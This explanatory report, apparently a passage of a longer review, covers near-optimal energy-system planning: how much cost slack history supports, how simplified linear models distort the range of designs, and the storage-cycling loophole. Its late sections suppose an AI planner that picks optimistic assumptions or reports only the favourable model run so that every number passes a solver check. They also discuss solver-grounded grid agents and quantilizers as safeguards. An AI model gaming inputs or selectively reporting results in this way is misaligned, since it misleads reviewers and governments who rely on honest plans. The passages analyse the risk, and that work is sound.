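|---|---|
| Public acceptance | 9 of 18 |
| Differences between investors | 13 of 26 |
| Both | 12 of 22 |

Chance alone would produce an improvement in half the cases. But the surveys began in 2009, 19 years into the period, and an emission limit is a crude stand-in for public opinion. Crebas suggests that the way he added these factors may explain the result. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this version of the idea than against the idea in general.

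Hindsight probably explains a good part of the British excess. Suppose the two-source country builds only wind because it expects wind to cost €50 per MWh and solar €52, but solar turns out to cost €45. A hindcast would put the real system 11% above the least cost, although the planners chose the cheapest option they could see. Britain's investors were in a similar position. In the 1990s, estimates put the cost of nuclear power above that of gas, but nuclear costs later fell, and few people expected gas prices to rise or demand to fall.

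Trutnevyte proposes two reruns of the hindcast that would test this, one with the forecasts of the time and one with a model that has limited foresight. *Which model features matter?* (2020), a comparison of five European power market models, found that limited foresight changed the results considerably when carbon prices were low but made little difference when they were high. Britain had no carbon price for more than half of the period, so the effect on the hindcast could be large. The study compared models of the future, so it doesn't show whether limited foresight brings a model closer to history.

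Markets and institutions may also have failed to find the cheapest system. A private company looks for a profitable investment, which need not be the one that lowers the country's total cost. The regional electricity companies owned shares in some of the gas plants whose costs they passed on to customers. Passing on those costs was justified if competition was worth the money, but it was a failure if it mostly benefited the plants' owners. The Sizewell B nuclear plant, which the government approved in 1986, opened only in 1994 because of uncertain public support and the industry's debts.

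The model's costs could also be wrong. Trutnevyte found hardly any historical data on operation and maintenance costs, so she used figures from studies in the 2000s. Her randomly varied inputs cover such errors, and the excess cost by 2014 never fell below 9%. They don't cover costs that the model omits, such as air pollution from coal and long-term storage of nuclear waste. Because the model's path includes more coal and nuclear than Britain built, counting those costs would make that path more expensive and probably narrow the gap.

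The British study can't show how much of the excess came from each of these causes. Hindsight and climate policy best fit the timing of the excess, which grew mostly after 2004, when gas prices rose, demand fell and renewables arrived.

### How much slack does history support?

Neumann and Brown list ten studies that searched for alternatives in energy models, including their own. Of the nine that state a highest slack, five used 10%, and the others used 15%, 20%, 23% and 25%. Trutnevyte's 23% comes from her hindcast. She wrote in 2016 that there was little evidence on the right level, and that the only data came from Swiss interviews in which people said they would accept 30% higher costs to reach other goals. Nine years later, Lombardi and colleagues still called the historical support narrow and asked for more research in other settings.

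Judging by the British case alone, a modeler who wants a range of plans that will contain the real future should allow at least 10–20% slack over 25 years. A 5% range would have missed the path Britain took. The British figure is much less useful to a government deciding how much extra to spend, because it includes costs that nobody chose, such as the cost of guessing gas prices wrong, and so doesn't measure what the British were willing to pay.

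The percentages aren't easy to compare with those in studies of near-optimal designs either. Trutnevyte measured the excess in cumulative cost over 25 years, whereas most of those studies apply the slack to the cost of a single future year. Her two paths also started with the same plants in 1990 and retired them on the same dates. Much of the system therefore couldn't differ, and the excess on the remaining decisions was probably larger than 9–23%. Most models of a future Europe build nearly everything new, so the same percentage there applies to far more decisions.

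## Is the flatness real or produced by simplified models?

Assuming that nearly everything is built new is only one of the simplifications behind the wide ranges. Energy models are so large that researchers usually write them as linear programs, as Hajikazemi and Steinke note. These programs need fixed prices, and modelers often keep them solvable by merging regions and hours and planning for a single future year. A skeptic could argue that these simplifications remove the features that make one design clearly cheaper than another, and that the real near-optimal space is much narrower.

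A missing cost can make the space look wider or narrower than it is. In the two-source country with 2% slack, solar can supply up to 50 TWh because it costs €2 more per MWh than wind. If the model left out €3 per MWh of grid costs for solar, the true gap is €5 and solar can supply only 20 TWh. If it left out €2 per MWh of grid costs for wind instead, the gap disappears and the country can choose any mix. The space is narrower than it looks only if the missing costs fall mainly on designs far from the optimum.

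### Plants that come in whole units

A linear model allows fractional units, such as a third of a boiler. Suppose the two-source country can build wind and solar farms only in blocks of equal output. With blocks of 5 TWh, 11 plans are within 2% of the least cost. With blocks of 10 TWh there are six, and with blocks of 20 TWh there are three, none with more than 40 TWh of solar. The linear model also allows every plan made of whole blocks, so for a given budget in euros it includes every plan the country could build, along with many that the country couldn't.

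Requiring whole units can also widen the range when the slack is a percentage of the least cost. If each block produces 30 TWh, the country needs four and the least cost rises to €6 billion. A 2% slack is then €120 million, which pays for two solar blocks, or 60 TWh.

Schricker, Schuler and colleagues (2023), in *Gotta catch ‘em all*, listed the designs that an industrial site could build from available plant sizes at a slack of 1%. They first mapped the space as if plants could have any size, using 2,144 searches to cover at least 95% of its volume. They then divided it into boxes. They kept all the designs in a box if every corner was near-optimal, discarded the box if no corner was, and otherwise split it and repeated the check on the pieces.

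All 128 designs include wind turbines and heat storage, and none includes an organic Rankine cycle, a machine that generates electricity from waste heat. Linear models hardly ever have a technology that every near-optimal design must avoid, but minimum plant sizes can create one, because even the smallest machine for sale may cost too much.

The site still has many options at 1% slack, but the number 128 depends on the plant sizes the researchers assumed. They didn't compare the ranges with and without requiring whole units, so the result doesn't show how much of the original width was artificial. Their method also relies on each technology costing the same per unit at any size.

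Ignoring the fact that equipment comes in whole units matters less in a model of a continent. The least-cost European system in Neumann and Brown's study has about 750 GW of wind power, and a 5-megawatt turbine is 1/150,000 of that. Power lines come in larger steps, but Neumann and Brown cite their own earlier comparison, in which treating line capacity as continuous was as accurate as solving for whole lines, given the error that solvers normally tolerate in such problems. They consider merging locations a more serious simplification.

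### Prices that fall as more is built

Large plants often cost less per unit than small ones, and technologies tend to get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Linear programs can't account for economies of scale, as *Bottom-up energy supply optimization of a national building stock* (2020) points out, although programs with yes-or-no variables can.

Suppose that wind in the two-source country costs €60 per MWh at first and solar €62, and that each TWh built lowers the price of all output from that source by 10 cents. At 100 TWh, wind costs €50 and solar €52, the same as in the original example. The two extreme plans cost what they did before, but the mixed plans become much more expensive:

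| Solar (TWh) | Wind (TWh) | Above least cost, fixed prices | Above least cost, falling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 50 | 50 | 2% | 12% |
| 90 | 10 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 0 | 4% | 4% |

There are now two separate optima, all wind and all solar, because any small step away from either raises the cost. With 5% slack, the country can have up to about 13 TWh of solar or at least 97 TWh, but nothing in between. Minimizing and maximizing solar would still give a range from zero to 100 TWh, and a minister who picked the middle of that range would overspend by 12%.

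Here, unlike in a linear model, a blend of two near-optimal designs may not be near-optimal, and the first percent of slack may not widen the range of designs the most. The country can have at most 10 TWh of solar at just under 4% slack, but it can have 100 TWh at 4%.

Fixed prices can also make a model exclude cheap designs. If a modeler fixes wind at €50, since the country already builds it at scale, and solar at its starting price of €62, a 5% slack allows only about 21 TWh of solar. That rules out the all-solar plan, even though it costs only 4% more than the cheapest one.

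How much a country's purchases lower a technology's price through experience depends on its share of world production. A small country hardly affects the price of solar panels, but Europe's orders could do a lot to lower the price of electrolyzers. The linear models behind the European ranges can't represent this effect, so they provide no evidence of its size. The tools for mapping the space are also an obstacle because, as Lombardi and colleagues note, methods based on its geometry work only for convex problems, which exclude economies of scale.

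### Coarse regions and time steps

Long time steps favor designs that depend on the weather. Suppose the wind blows only every other hour. A model with hourly steps has to store half the electricity people use, while a model with two-hour steps averages the wind into a steady breeze at half strength and builds no storage. Large regions similarly hide crowded power lines, but they can also make wind look too expensive, because the model averages a windy hill with the sheltered valley beside it. Merging regions can therefore bias the width of the near-optimal space in either direction. Neumann and Brown say that finer detail than their 100 regions and two-hour steps would better capture extreme weather and the wind and solar power lost to grid bottlenecks.

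*Systematic temporal aggregation for rapid modeling to generate alternatives of energy systems* (Simarik, Delubac and colleagues, 2025) studies how to condense a year of data for searches for near-optimal plans. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that near-optimal designs are less sensitive to condensing than the least-cost design. This is plausible, because a small error can move the optimum a long way across a flat region. In the two-source country, raising the price of wind by €3 changes the cheapest plan from all wind to all solar, but the even split stays within 2% of the least cost at either price.

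That finding is about which designs remain cheap, and the width of the near-optimal space could still shrink. Schricker and colleagues represent each year with four typical days and ask for more tests. Four typical days are unlikely to capture a rare windless week, which could be what makes a system without long-term storage expensive. Neumann and Brown's price study doesn't settle this, because it compared its coarse and detailed models only on least-cost results.

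### Starting from the existing system

Suppose the two-source country already has wind farms that produce 60 TWh a year, so it only has to choose how to produce the other 40 TWh. If the model includes payments for these farms in the system cost, a 2% slack is €100 million, and solar can supply all 40 TWh. If it leaves them out, the least cost is €2 billion, a 2% slack is €40 million, and solar can supply at most 20 TWh. A model that builds everything from scratch would allow up to 50 TWh of solar. Existing plants can also add options, because a plant that is already paid for may be cheap to keep.

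A model of a single future year also leaves out whether the country can build the system in time. A cheap design for 2050 may require more turbines in the five years before then than factories can make. But planning the whole path also adds options, because the same plant could open in 2030 or in 2040. According to Lombardi and colleagues, the vast majority of MGA studies plan for one future year, and it is less clear how to define a near-optimal space over several periods.

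Schricker and colleagues tested this in their 2026 study, which follows a German industrial site from 2025 to 2045 in five-year steps. The site starts with gas boilers and other old equipment, which is gradually retired. They tracked the capacity of 14 technology groups in each of the five years, giving 70 totals. Twelve of these can't vary, mainly because the site can add very little in 2025.

They also used seven scenarios for the prices of electricity, gas, hydrogen and carbon dioxide certificates. A pathway counts as near-optimal only if its regret stays within a set percentage in every scenario. The best pathway has a worst-case regret of 2.2%. The researchers compared the ranges at several tolerances with those at 10%:

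| Regret tolerance | Average width of the ranges, relative to 10% | Least width that concavity allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | about 30% | 4% |
| 3.5% | about 60% | 17% |

The last column follows from the averaging proof and starts at 2.2% because no pathway exists below that. The ranges widen much faster than the proof requires, so at this site the flatness persists with both an existing system and a 20-year path. Some decisions are still required at the 2.5% tolerance. For example, the site must buy a large share of the available wind and solar contracts in 2025 and keep its gas connection until 2045, although it can retire all its gas-only boilers from 2035.

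The model probably understates the freedom in one respect. The investment plan is the same in all seven scenarios, and only the operation of the plants adapts to prices. A real company could revise its plan in 2035, once it knew more.

### Idle plants and missing physics

Much of the width in the 2026 study consists of plants that hardly run. When a solver minimizes gas boilers, it may replace them with many hydrogen-ready boilers, which is a real alternative. When it maximizes electrolyzers, it may add them to a system that doesn't need them. Schricker and colleagues separated the two cases by looking at all the searches that never reward extra capacity. They classify any capacity above the highest level found in these searches as surplus, because it adds to other equipment without replacing any.

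Nearly all the capacity for making hydrogen on site was surplus. The ranges for wind and solar power contained no surplus, whether the power was generated on site or bought by contract. Surplus capacity also restricts the other choices because it uses up the budget. At a 2.5% tolerance, fixing the amount of one technology typically leaves the ranges of the others at 87% of their original width, but at only 58% if the fixed amount includes surplus.

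A planner choosing between gas and hydrogen gains little from an idle electrolyzer. But the model doesn't simulate equipment failures, so a spare boiler that an engineer would want as backup also counts as surplus. Schricker and colleagues therefore marked the surplus in their results instead of removing it.

Neumann and Brown also leave out grid stability and reserves, the plants that stand ready in case others fail. Heavy spinning turbines help keep the grid's frequency steady, while solar panels and batteries need special controls or extra equipment to do the same. In a system that still uses gas, this cost would fall mainly on the designs with the least gas, so leaving it out makes the space look too wide. In a fully renewable system, nearly every design has this cost, so leaving it out may have little effect on the width.

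Their model even lets a battery charge and discharge at the same time, because forbidding this would make the problem nonconvex. The full physics of AC power is also nonconvex. Designs that fail under it, like the one in Viens and colleagues' three-location network, should drop out of the near-optimal space, but one small network doesn't show how often this happens.

### What simplified models hide

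Aggregation can also make the space look too narrow. Suppose a country has ten equally windy regions, each with room for 20 TWh of wind power. A model that treats the country as one location has a single plan for 100 TWh, but the country could fill any five of the ten regions, which gives 252 plans at the same cost. Lombardi and colleagues point out that even a detailed model can miss such plans if the search covers only national totals.

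Fixed prices hide designs as well. Let c be the model's prices and c′ the true ones, with each true price at most a fraction δ above or below the model's. Let x′ be the cheapest design under the true prices. If no price or quantity is negative, then

cᵀx′ ≤ [(1 + δ) / (1 − δ)] × C*

This holds because, at the true prices, x′ costs no more than the model's optimum, which costs at most (1 + δ)C*. Going back to the model's prices can raise the cost of x′ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − δ).

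When δ is 2.5%, any design that might turn out to be cheapest costs at most 5.1% more than the model's optimum, so a slack of 5% covers almost all of these designs. When δ is 20%, this limit rises to 50%. The limit is the worst case, but forecasts can be wrong by more than 20%, as the fourfold range of Danish battery prices suggests. A search with 5% slack and one set of prices can therefore exclude designs that will turn out to be the cheapest.

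Researchers found this kind of flatness without MGA. Neumann and Brown cite two studies by Schlachtberger and colleagues, from 2017 and 2018, that modeled Europe with 30 regions. One varied the amount of new transmission and the other varied inputs such as technology costs. Neumann and Brown report that many technologically different systems in these studies had similar total costs. This is evidence that the MGA search doesn't create the flatness. However, simplified models could still be creating it, because these studies also merged Europe into a small number of regions.

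### What would sustain a near-optimal design in a market?

A design can be near-optimal in a detailed model and still not attract investors. In most countries, private companies build power plants, and the least-cost design is the one that a perfectly competitive market would choose. Finke and colleagues work out what would have to change for the market to choose another design. An MGA search maximizes a weighted sum of properties, wᵀDx, under a cost cap. Let μ be the amount by which that sum would rise if the budget grew by one euro. The same design then also solves

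minimize cᵀx − (1/μ) wᵀDx subject to Ax ≤ b

A property with weight wᵢ therefore receives a subsidy of wᵢ/μ per unit, or pays a charge if its weight is negative. The market prices are the shadow prices of the demand constraints in the MGA search, divided by μ to convert them to euros.

In the two-source country with 2% slack, one more euro of slack allows another half a MWh of solar, so μ is 0.5 and the subsidy is €2 per MWh. Wind sets the market price at €50, which together with the subsidy covers solar's cost. For 50 TWh of solar, taxpayers pay €100 million a year, equal to the entire slack, to cover a loss that would otherwise fall on the solar owners.

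A charge of €2 per MWh on wind would support the same design, but the market price would rise to €52. Customers would then pay €200 million more, and the government would collect €100 million from the wind farms. The system costs €100 million more under either policy, so the choice between them only changes who pays.

Flat costs make subsidies hard to set. At a subsidy of exactly €2, every mix from all wind to all solar breaks even, so investors have no reason to choose the even split. At €1.90 they would build no solar, and at €2.10 they would build only solar. A government could avoid this problem by holding a tender for 50 TWh of solar. Real systems respond more gradually, because each additional solar park is worth less as more are built.

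Finke and colleagues applied the method to a multi-country power system and found that investments recovered their costs there too. This finding applies to the plants the model chooses to build, but owners of existing plants can still lose money if a subsidy brings in competitors that lower the market price.

The result also holds only if the linear model is right. In the example with falling prices, 100 TWh of wind costs €50 per MWh on average, but the last MWh adds only €40 to the total cost. If competition pushed the price down to €40, owners would lose €10 on every MWh they sold.

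### Testing the width in a detailed model

Researchers could measure how much of the width is artificial by taking designs from a simplified model and calculating their costs in a more detailed one:

1. Collect designs from the simplified model, including the least-cost design, the extremes and an even sample from the interior.
2. Fix the capacities of each design and run it in the detailed model, with hourly steps, more regions, reserves, realistic plant sizes and several weather years.
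3. Find the least cost in the detailed model, since the optimum may have moved too.
4. Report how many designs can't meet demand at all, how many exceed the slack, and how many stay within it.

Fixing every capacity is a strict test, because a design that fails might pass with slightly more storage. Planners who care only about the total amount of wind could fix that total and let the detailed model set the rest. Results for the extremes also need to be separate from those for the interior sample, because most extremes lie on the cost cap and even a small extra cost can push them over it.

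The third step may be impossible if the detailed model is too large to optimize. When the simplified model only leaves out costs and constraints, its least cost can't exceed the detailed model's, so researchers can still bound the detailed model's least cost from both sides. Suppose the simplified least cost is €100 billion, the cheapest design they tested costs €110 billion in the detailed model, and another costs €115 billion. The detailed optimum is between €100 billion and €110 billion, so the €115 billion design costs between 4.5% and 15% more than the optimum. Researchers would need a better lower bound to tell whether that design is within a 10% slack.

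Published checks cover only parts of this test. Grochowicz and colleagues varied only the weather in their 41-year runs, and Lau and colleagues checked their blended designs in the same model that produced the original designs.

The test also misses designs that the simplified model wrongly excluded, such as the all-solar country when the modeler uses the starting price of solar. Researchers would have to run at least a few searches in the detailed model to find those designs.

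## What decides the plan when many designs cost almost the same?

A least-cost model returns one plan even when many others cost nearly the same. In the two-source country, raising the price of wind by just over 4% changes that plan from all wind to all solar. Assuming a longer life for solar panels can have the same effect. At the prices and 4% discount rate in Neumann and Brown's European study, solar costs about €63 per kilowatt a year if the panels last 25 years, as the study assumes, and just under €60 if they last 30. In the two-source country, that drop of nearly 6% would bring solar from €52 to €49 per MWh, below the price of wind, and the model would switch to solar.

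Lombardi and colleagues describe the same reversal in larger models. A least-cost plan may rely on wind and include hardly any solar, but a slightly different, equally plausible price forecast can produce the opposite. They warn that a country that relies too heavily on one such plan may lock itself into a technology for no good reason.

### Corners and ties

Linear models switch this abruptly because solvers look for the best value at a corner, where a design has at most as many non-zero quantities as the model has requirements. The two-source country has one requirement, the 100 TWh of demand, so its cheapest plan uses one source. The version with a calm year and a cloudy year has two requirements, and its cheapest plan uses both sources. Real models have a requirement for every hour and place, so they return mixes. Between two sites with similar weather, though, the solver still tends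 to fill the slightly better one before building at the other.

Suppose that wind and solar both cost €52 per MWh. Every mix then costs €5.2 billion, so the plan the planner sees depends on the solver. The simplex method stops at a corner of the feasible region, so it returns all wind or all solar, depending on where it starts and which edge it tries first. An interior-point method, which moves through the middle of the region, stops at 50 TWh of each. If the user switches on a final step called crossover, that method also ends at a corner.

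Exact ties are rare in real data, but solvers stop slightly short of the exact optimum, so near-ties can behave like exact ties. Neumann and Brown's zero-emissions system costs €246 billion a year. With a tolerance of one part in 100,000, a solver could stop at any design within about €2.5 million a year of that cost.

### Random noise in the prices

Modelers sometimes break ties on purpose. PyPSA-Eur, the open model of the European power system that Neumann and Brown used in their study, has an option called "noisy costs". According to the model's settings guide, *Configuration*, this option adds a random amount between 0.009 and 0.011 to the running cost of generators, and between 0.09 and 0.11 to the capital cost of lines and links. For generators this is about one cent per MWh, and the amounts added to any two generators differ by at most a fifth of a cent.

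If wind and solar tie in the two-source country, a random cost difference of a fifth of a cent per MWh over 100 TWh comes to €200,000 a year, or 0.004% of the total cost. That is enough to make the plan all wind or all solar, and a new random draw can reverse the result. In the European system, €200,000 is well below the €2.5 million tolerance, so the noise might not settle a tie of that size.

The noise barely changes the total cost, but it can determine which of two similar regions gets the turbines, and the finished map doesn't show that this happened. Modelers can check by running the model with several random draws and treating whatever changes between runs as undecided. A planner who is willing to let chance decide could also draw openly from the designs within a stated slack of the lowest cost.

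Developers add other small costs for a specific purpose. In PyPSA's *stochastic problem* example, solar has a running cost of 0.01. The developers explain in a comment that they want the model to switch off surplus solar panels and wind turbines instead of destroying stored energy, and to switch off solar before wind. But in an older copy of the example, wind has a running cost of 0.02. A solver that minimizes cost switches off the more expensive source first, so those numbers would make it cut wind before solar. Few users would notice, because the total cost hardly changes.

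### Storage as a way to waste energy

A storage plant that returns 80% of the energy it takes in wastes 20 MWh if it charges 100 MWh and discharges 80 MWh in the same hour. Linear models often allow this, including Neumann and Brown's, and a solver will do it whenever wasting energy lowers the cost.

Kittel and Schill (2021), in *Renewable Energy Targets and Unintended Storage Cycling*, showed that a renewable energy target can make wasting electricity lower a plan's modeled cost. Many governments require renewables to supply a minimum share of electricity. If turbines are switched off when there is too much wind, the output they could have produced doesn't count toward the target. If storage loses 20 MWh instead, the turbines can generate 20 MWh more, which counts even though nobody uses it. The plan can then meet the target with fewer wind farms and burn more coal in other hours.

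They measured the effect in a small model that loosely resembles Germany, with 520 TWh of yearly demand and an 80% renewable target. The model can build wind, solar, coal, gas and storage. The outcome depends on which plants have to make up for the energy that storage loses:

| Who makes up for storage losses | Wasteful cycling | Carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables only | None | Baseline |
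| Renewables and fossil plants, in proportion to the target | Yes | 6% higher |
| Fossil plants only | Yes | 25% higher |

The last two versions require less renewable generation even without the loophole, so 6% and 25% overstate what the loophole adds. The loophole also leads the model to build much less wind power and slightly more solar. Below a 40% renewable share, the model builds no storage, so the loophole has no effect. The problem then grows with the target, but at 100% the first two versions become identical and neither wastes energy this way.

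Kittel and Schill also asked people who work on 18 European models whether they had seen this behavior. It had appeared in 12, and they couldn't find out about the other six. So the loophole is common, but the survey doesn't show that it changed the advice any government received.

They recommend requiring renewables to cover all storage losses. An 80% target written this way gives a renewable share of 81.16% under the proportional definition, and they consider this small overshoot acceptable for closing the loophole.

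Adding a small running cost stops a model from wasting turbine output if waste would otherwise cost the same as switching the turbines off, but not if the target rewards waste. In that case, Kittel and Schill found that the running cost of storage would have to be far above that of current technologies. They advise against raising it that much because the model would then build too little storage.

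Even a well-chosen variable cost can fail to stop the cycling if the solver's tolerance is too loose. At a running cost of €0.01 per MWh, for example, generating 100 TWh just to destroy it costs €1 million, which is within the €2.5 million tolerance. Parzen, Kittel and colleagues (2021), in *Alleviate energy system model distortions through variable costs*, studied this remedy in 124 simulations and found that the right cost depends on which components it applies to and on the solver's accuracy.

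Searches for near-optimal designs may be more exposed to the loophole because they replace the cost objective with another one. In these searches, a tiny cost discourages waste only when the budget is tight. A search that maximizes the energy from wind farms could even favor wasting that energy in storage, because the turbines could then run when nobody needs the power.

### Crowded sites and idle lines

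A design can also meet every requirement and still be hard to defend. Lombardi and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which least-cost designs concentrated wind farms at a few of the windiest sites or included power lines that carried far less than they could. These studies show that such designs occur, but not how often.

Crowding results from a corner solution. If wind power from one region is 1% cheaper than from its neighbor, a linear model may fill the first region to its limit, even though moving half of those turbines next door would raise their combined cost by only about 0.5%. Idle lines are harder to judge, because a line that is nearly empty for most of the year can still be worth its price if it prevents shortages during a few windless weeks. Residents along the route may not be persuaded by that argument.

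Least-cost models also tend to favor a few kinds of generator when they assume fixed fuel prices and weather. Lombardi and colleagues cite research in which slightly more expensive systems with a wider mix of generators coped better with shocks such as a jump in fuel prices.

### What would a stronger planner change?

A more capable AI system might solve a linear model faster than today's software or choose a different plan among those tied for the lowest cost, but it couldn't find a cheaper one. In the two-source country, each TWh costs at least €50 million and the country needs 100 TWh, so no plan can cost less than €5 billion. An ordinary solver finds a plan at that price. Solvers produce a similar proof for any linear model they solve, up to their tolerance.

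A stronger planner could do better in models that aren't linear. In the version of the two-source country with falling prices, a search that moves in small steps from all solar would get stuck there, with a plan that costs 4% too much. A better search would also find the cheaper all-wind plan. Savings like this are a good reason to want a stronger planner.

A planner that also sets the assumptions has much more influence over the result. In the two-source country, it could justify an all-solar plan by assuming that panels last 30 years, which would put the reported cost at about €4.9 billion, less than the all-wind plan. If the panels last only 25 years, the plan costs €5.2 billion, 4% more than all wind. A cost cap of 2% wouldn't prevent this, because the planner would calculate the cap from the same assumption. The cap limits the real loss only if the cost assumptions are right, or at least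 set by someone else.

This can happen without bad intentions. Optimistic inputs would help a system trained to produce plans with low reported costs or to win approval for a particular kind of plan. When many designs cost almost the same, small changes to the inputs are enough to change which one looks cheapest, and each change can look reasonable to a reviewer.

A planner can also affect things that the model treats as fixed, such as demand, equipment prices and public opinion. An AI system that negotiates with turbine suppliers could change the price of wind power, and one that writes the demand forecast could change how much the country builds. Checking that the plan is optimal wouldn't reveal either influence, because both change the model's inputs. These concerns about assumptions and outside influence are arguments, and the experiments with AI agents described below don't test them.

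### Agents that use a solver

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) reviews early efforts to connect language models to the software engineers use to study power grids. Its examples from 2025 include GridMind, which combines language models with software for running a grid at the lowest cost and testing it against equipment failures, and Grid-Agent, in which one agent proposes fixes and another tests them in isolation. Other systems turn a written description of a scheduling problem into a model that a solver can run.

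Rojas and colleagues propose a rule, which they call solver-grounded design, for all such systems. A system may report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed a check. The language model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the result, while the tools do the calculations. The check tests whether the result respects physical and operating limits, and whether every number in the answer matches the tool's output. If the check fails, the system must report the failure instead of making up a number.

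They tested the rule on four tasks. Three of these have a solver, so they could compare a language model working alone with an agent that uses one:

| Task | Measure | Language model alone | Agent with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule electric car charging (GPT-4o) | Energy that drivers requested but didn't get | 209 kWh | 28 kWh |
| Calculate power flows on a test grid with 118 connection points (three models) | Average power imbalance per connection point | 61 to 95 MW | Under 0.000001 MW |
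| Repair a faulty grid (GPT-4o) | Faults fully repaired | 3 of 39 | 17 of 39 |

Someone who compared only costs would have chosen the language models' own charging schedules over the solver's, even though they were worse. GPT-4o's schedules cost $95 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's cost $63, compared with $101 for the solver's, because they delivered less energy to the cars. GPT-4o's schedules also reached an average peak of 77 kW at a site with a limit of 50 kW.

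The agent matched the solver's charging results exactly on all 20 test days. Rojas and colleagues point out that this is expected, since the agent gets its numbers from the solver. The charging and power-flow tests therefore measure how reliably a language model can pass on a request and report the answer. The repair task is harder because the agent has to decide what to do. It repaired 8 of 13 faults on the smallest grid and 3 of 13 on the largest.

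The agent's advantage in the repair task may come partly from having more attempts, since it could take up to 50 steps while the language model alone could propose only one action. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. None of the four tasks involves capacity expansion, where the assumptions matter most.

### What the rule doesn't check

The solver-grounded rule protects against invented numbers, but not against incorrect inputs or a model that represents the wrong problem. Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted tool can be wrong and note that engineers still verify the input assumptions before using the results.

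Their fourth task, wind forecasting, has no solver, so the system can only check that a forecast has the right format and that each value is between zero and 1,500 kW, roughly the turbine's maximum. With these checks and the most elaborate of the three prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's three-hour forecasts were off by an average of 1,102 kW. The same prompt with Gemini 3 Flash gave the best two-day forecasts of any method in the test, so the checks couldn't distinguish a good forecast from a useless one. Planning models also depend on forecasts that no solver can confirm, such as demand in 2050 or the price of batteries.

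In the repair task, the agent can cut customers' demand, which is a legitimate emergency measure, but the scores count only whether the grid works and how many limits it still violates. A repair that leaves a neighborhood without power can therefore score as well as one that adjusts a generator. This weakness in the scoring is not evidence that the agent exploited it.

A plan that exploits the storage loophole to waste energy would probably also pass the check, unless someone had added a test for simultaneous charging and discharging. It meets every requirement in the flawed model, and an agent could report its cost and emissions accurately. This is an inference, because Rojas and colleagues didn't test planning models. Ordinary solvers have already exploited the loophole without any AI.

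An agent could also run a planning model under many sets of assumptions and report only the run that favors a particular plan, which their experiments don't cover. The answer would pass because every number would come from the solver. In the two-source country, two runs would be enough, one with 25-year panels and one with 30-year panels.

A complete log of the runs and their inputs would expose this if someone read it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes traceable tool use and tamper-evident logs among the requirements for accountable agents. It also points to a branch of safety engineering that deals with hazards in systems whose parts all work but whose specifications are incomplete, which fairly describes the storage loophole. Based on a literature survey, it argues that limited formal verification and weak human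 oversight recur across power systems, vehicles, computing and communication networks.

Rojas and colleagues recommend additional safeguards, such as simulation or human approval, for tools that change the real system by sending a control command or submitting a market bid. Running a planning model does not change the real system, so it would not trigger those safeguards, even if a government later built the plan.

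## What does random or quantilized selection among designs cost?

Checking a plan's arithmetic can't reveal a flaw that the model leaves out, and a strong optimizer is likely to pick plans with such flaws because a missing cost makes a plan look cheap. A planner could optimize less by choosing a design at random, which would lose little money if many very different designs cost almost the same. The added cost depends on how many properties of interest the planner tracks, and the protection depends on which designs are in the draw.

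### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as an alternative to AI systems that always take the highest-scoring action. It needs a base distribution, which gives every option a starting probability and which people consider acceptably safe, and a fraction q. Applied to energy plans, the definition in Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, comes to four steps:

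1. Give every plan x a base probability p(x).
2. Rank the plans from cheapest to most expensive.
3. Keep the cheapest plans until their base probabilities add up to q.
4. Draw one of the kept plans, in proportion to its base probability.

At q = 100%, the quantilizer samples from the full base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer that picks the cheapest plan with nonzero base probability.

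Keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it back up to 100% multiplies each kept plan's chance by 1/q, and every other plan's chance falls to zero. (If a plan straddles the boundary, it gets only the part that fits.) So the chance Q(x) that the quantilizer picks plan x is never more than p(x)/q. Now let h(x) be the hidden harm of plan x, meaning the damage that the model's objective and constraints don't record. As long as h(x) is never negative,

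Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ Σ [p(x)/q] h(x) = (1/q) Σ p(x)h(x)

A quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a draw from the base distribution, or ten times for a 10% quantilizer and 100 times for a 1% quantilizer.

Suppose a planner has 1,000 equally likely plans, and one has a disastrous flaw that the model can't represent. With q = 10%, the planner draws at random from the cheapest 100. If the flawed plan is among them, the chance of picking it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the flaw makes it the cheapest plan, an optimizer picks it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a heap of apples, where a random pick is very likely fine if only one is rotten.

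The factor of 1/q is a worst case. If flaws were unrelated to cost, filtering for cheap plans would not, on average, make a flawed plan more likely. But some flaws lower the modeled cost, as the storage loophole did, so plans with those flaws tend to pass the filter.

Quantilized selection has the lowest expected cost of any rule that gives no plan more than 1/q times its base probability, because it gives the cheapest plans as much probability as that limit allows. Taylor proved this too, according to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work.

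The limit also holds when the ranking is wrong. An AI system that writes its own price assumptions can decide which plans count as the cheapest fraction, but it can't raise any plan's probability above 1/q times its base probability unless it also controls the base distribution. Drawing at random from the plans under a cost cap gives no such protection, because a dishonest planner could choose assumptions that leave only one plan under the cap, and that plan would then always be selected.

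### What a checker can confirm

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, because testing alone can miss serious failures. Their framework uses a world model to describe how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification to define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to check that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

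An energy plan fits this framework unusually well. The planning model serves as the world model, and the specification consists of the constraints and the cost cap. The verifier multiplies the plan by the table A, compares the result with b, and adds up the cost. It also needs proof of the least cost, because the cap depends on it. In the two-source country, the proof that no plan costs less than €5 billion takes 50 times the demand rule, w + s ≥ 100, and adds twice the rule s ≥ 0:

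50w + 52s ≥ 5,000

The left side is the cost of any plan in millions of euros. Solvers find the multipliers, here 50 and 2, while solving the original problem. That can take hours for a large model, but checking the multipliers takes only one pass of arithmetic.

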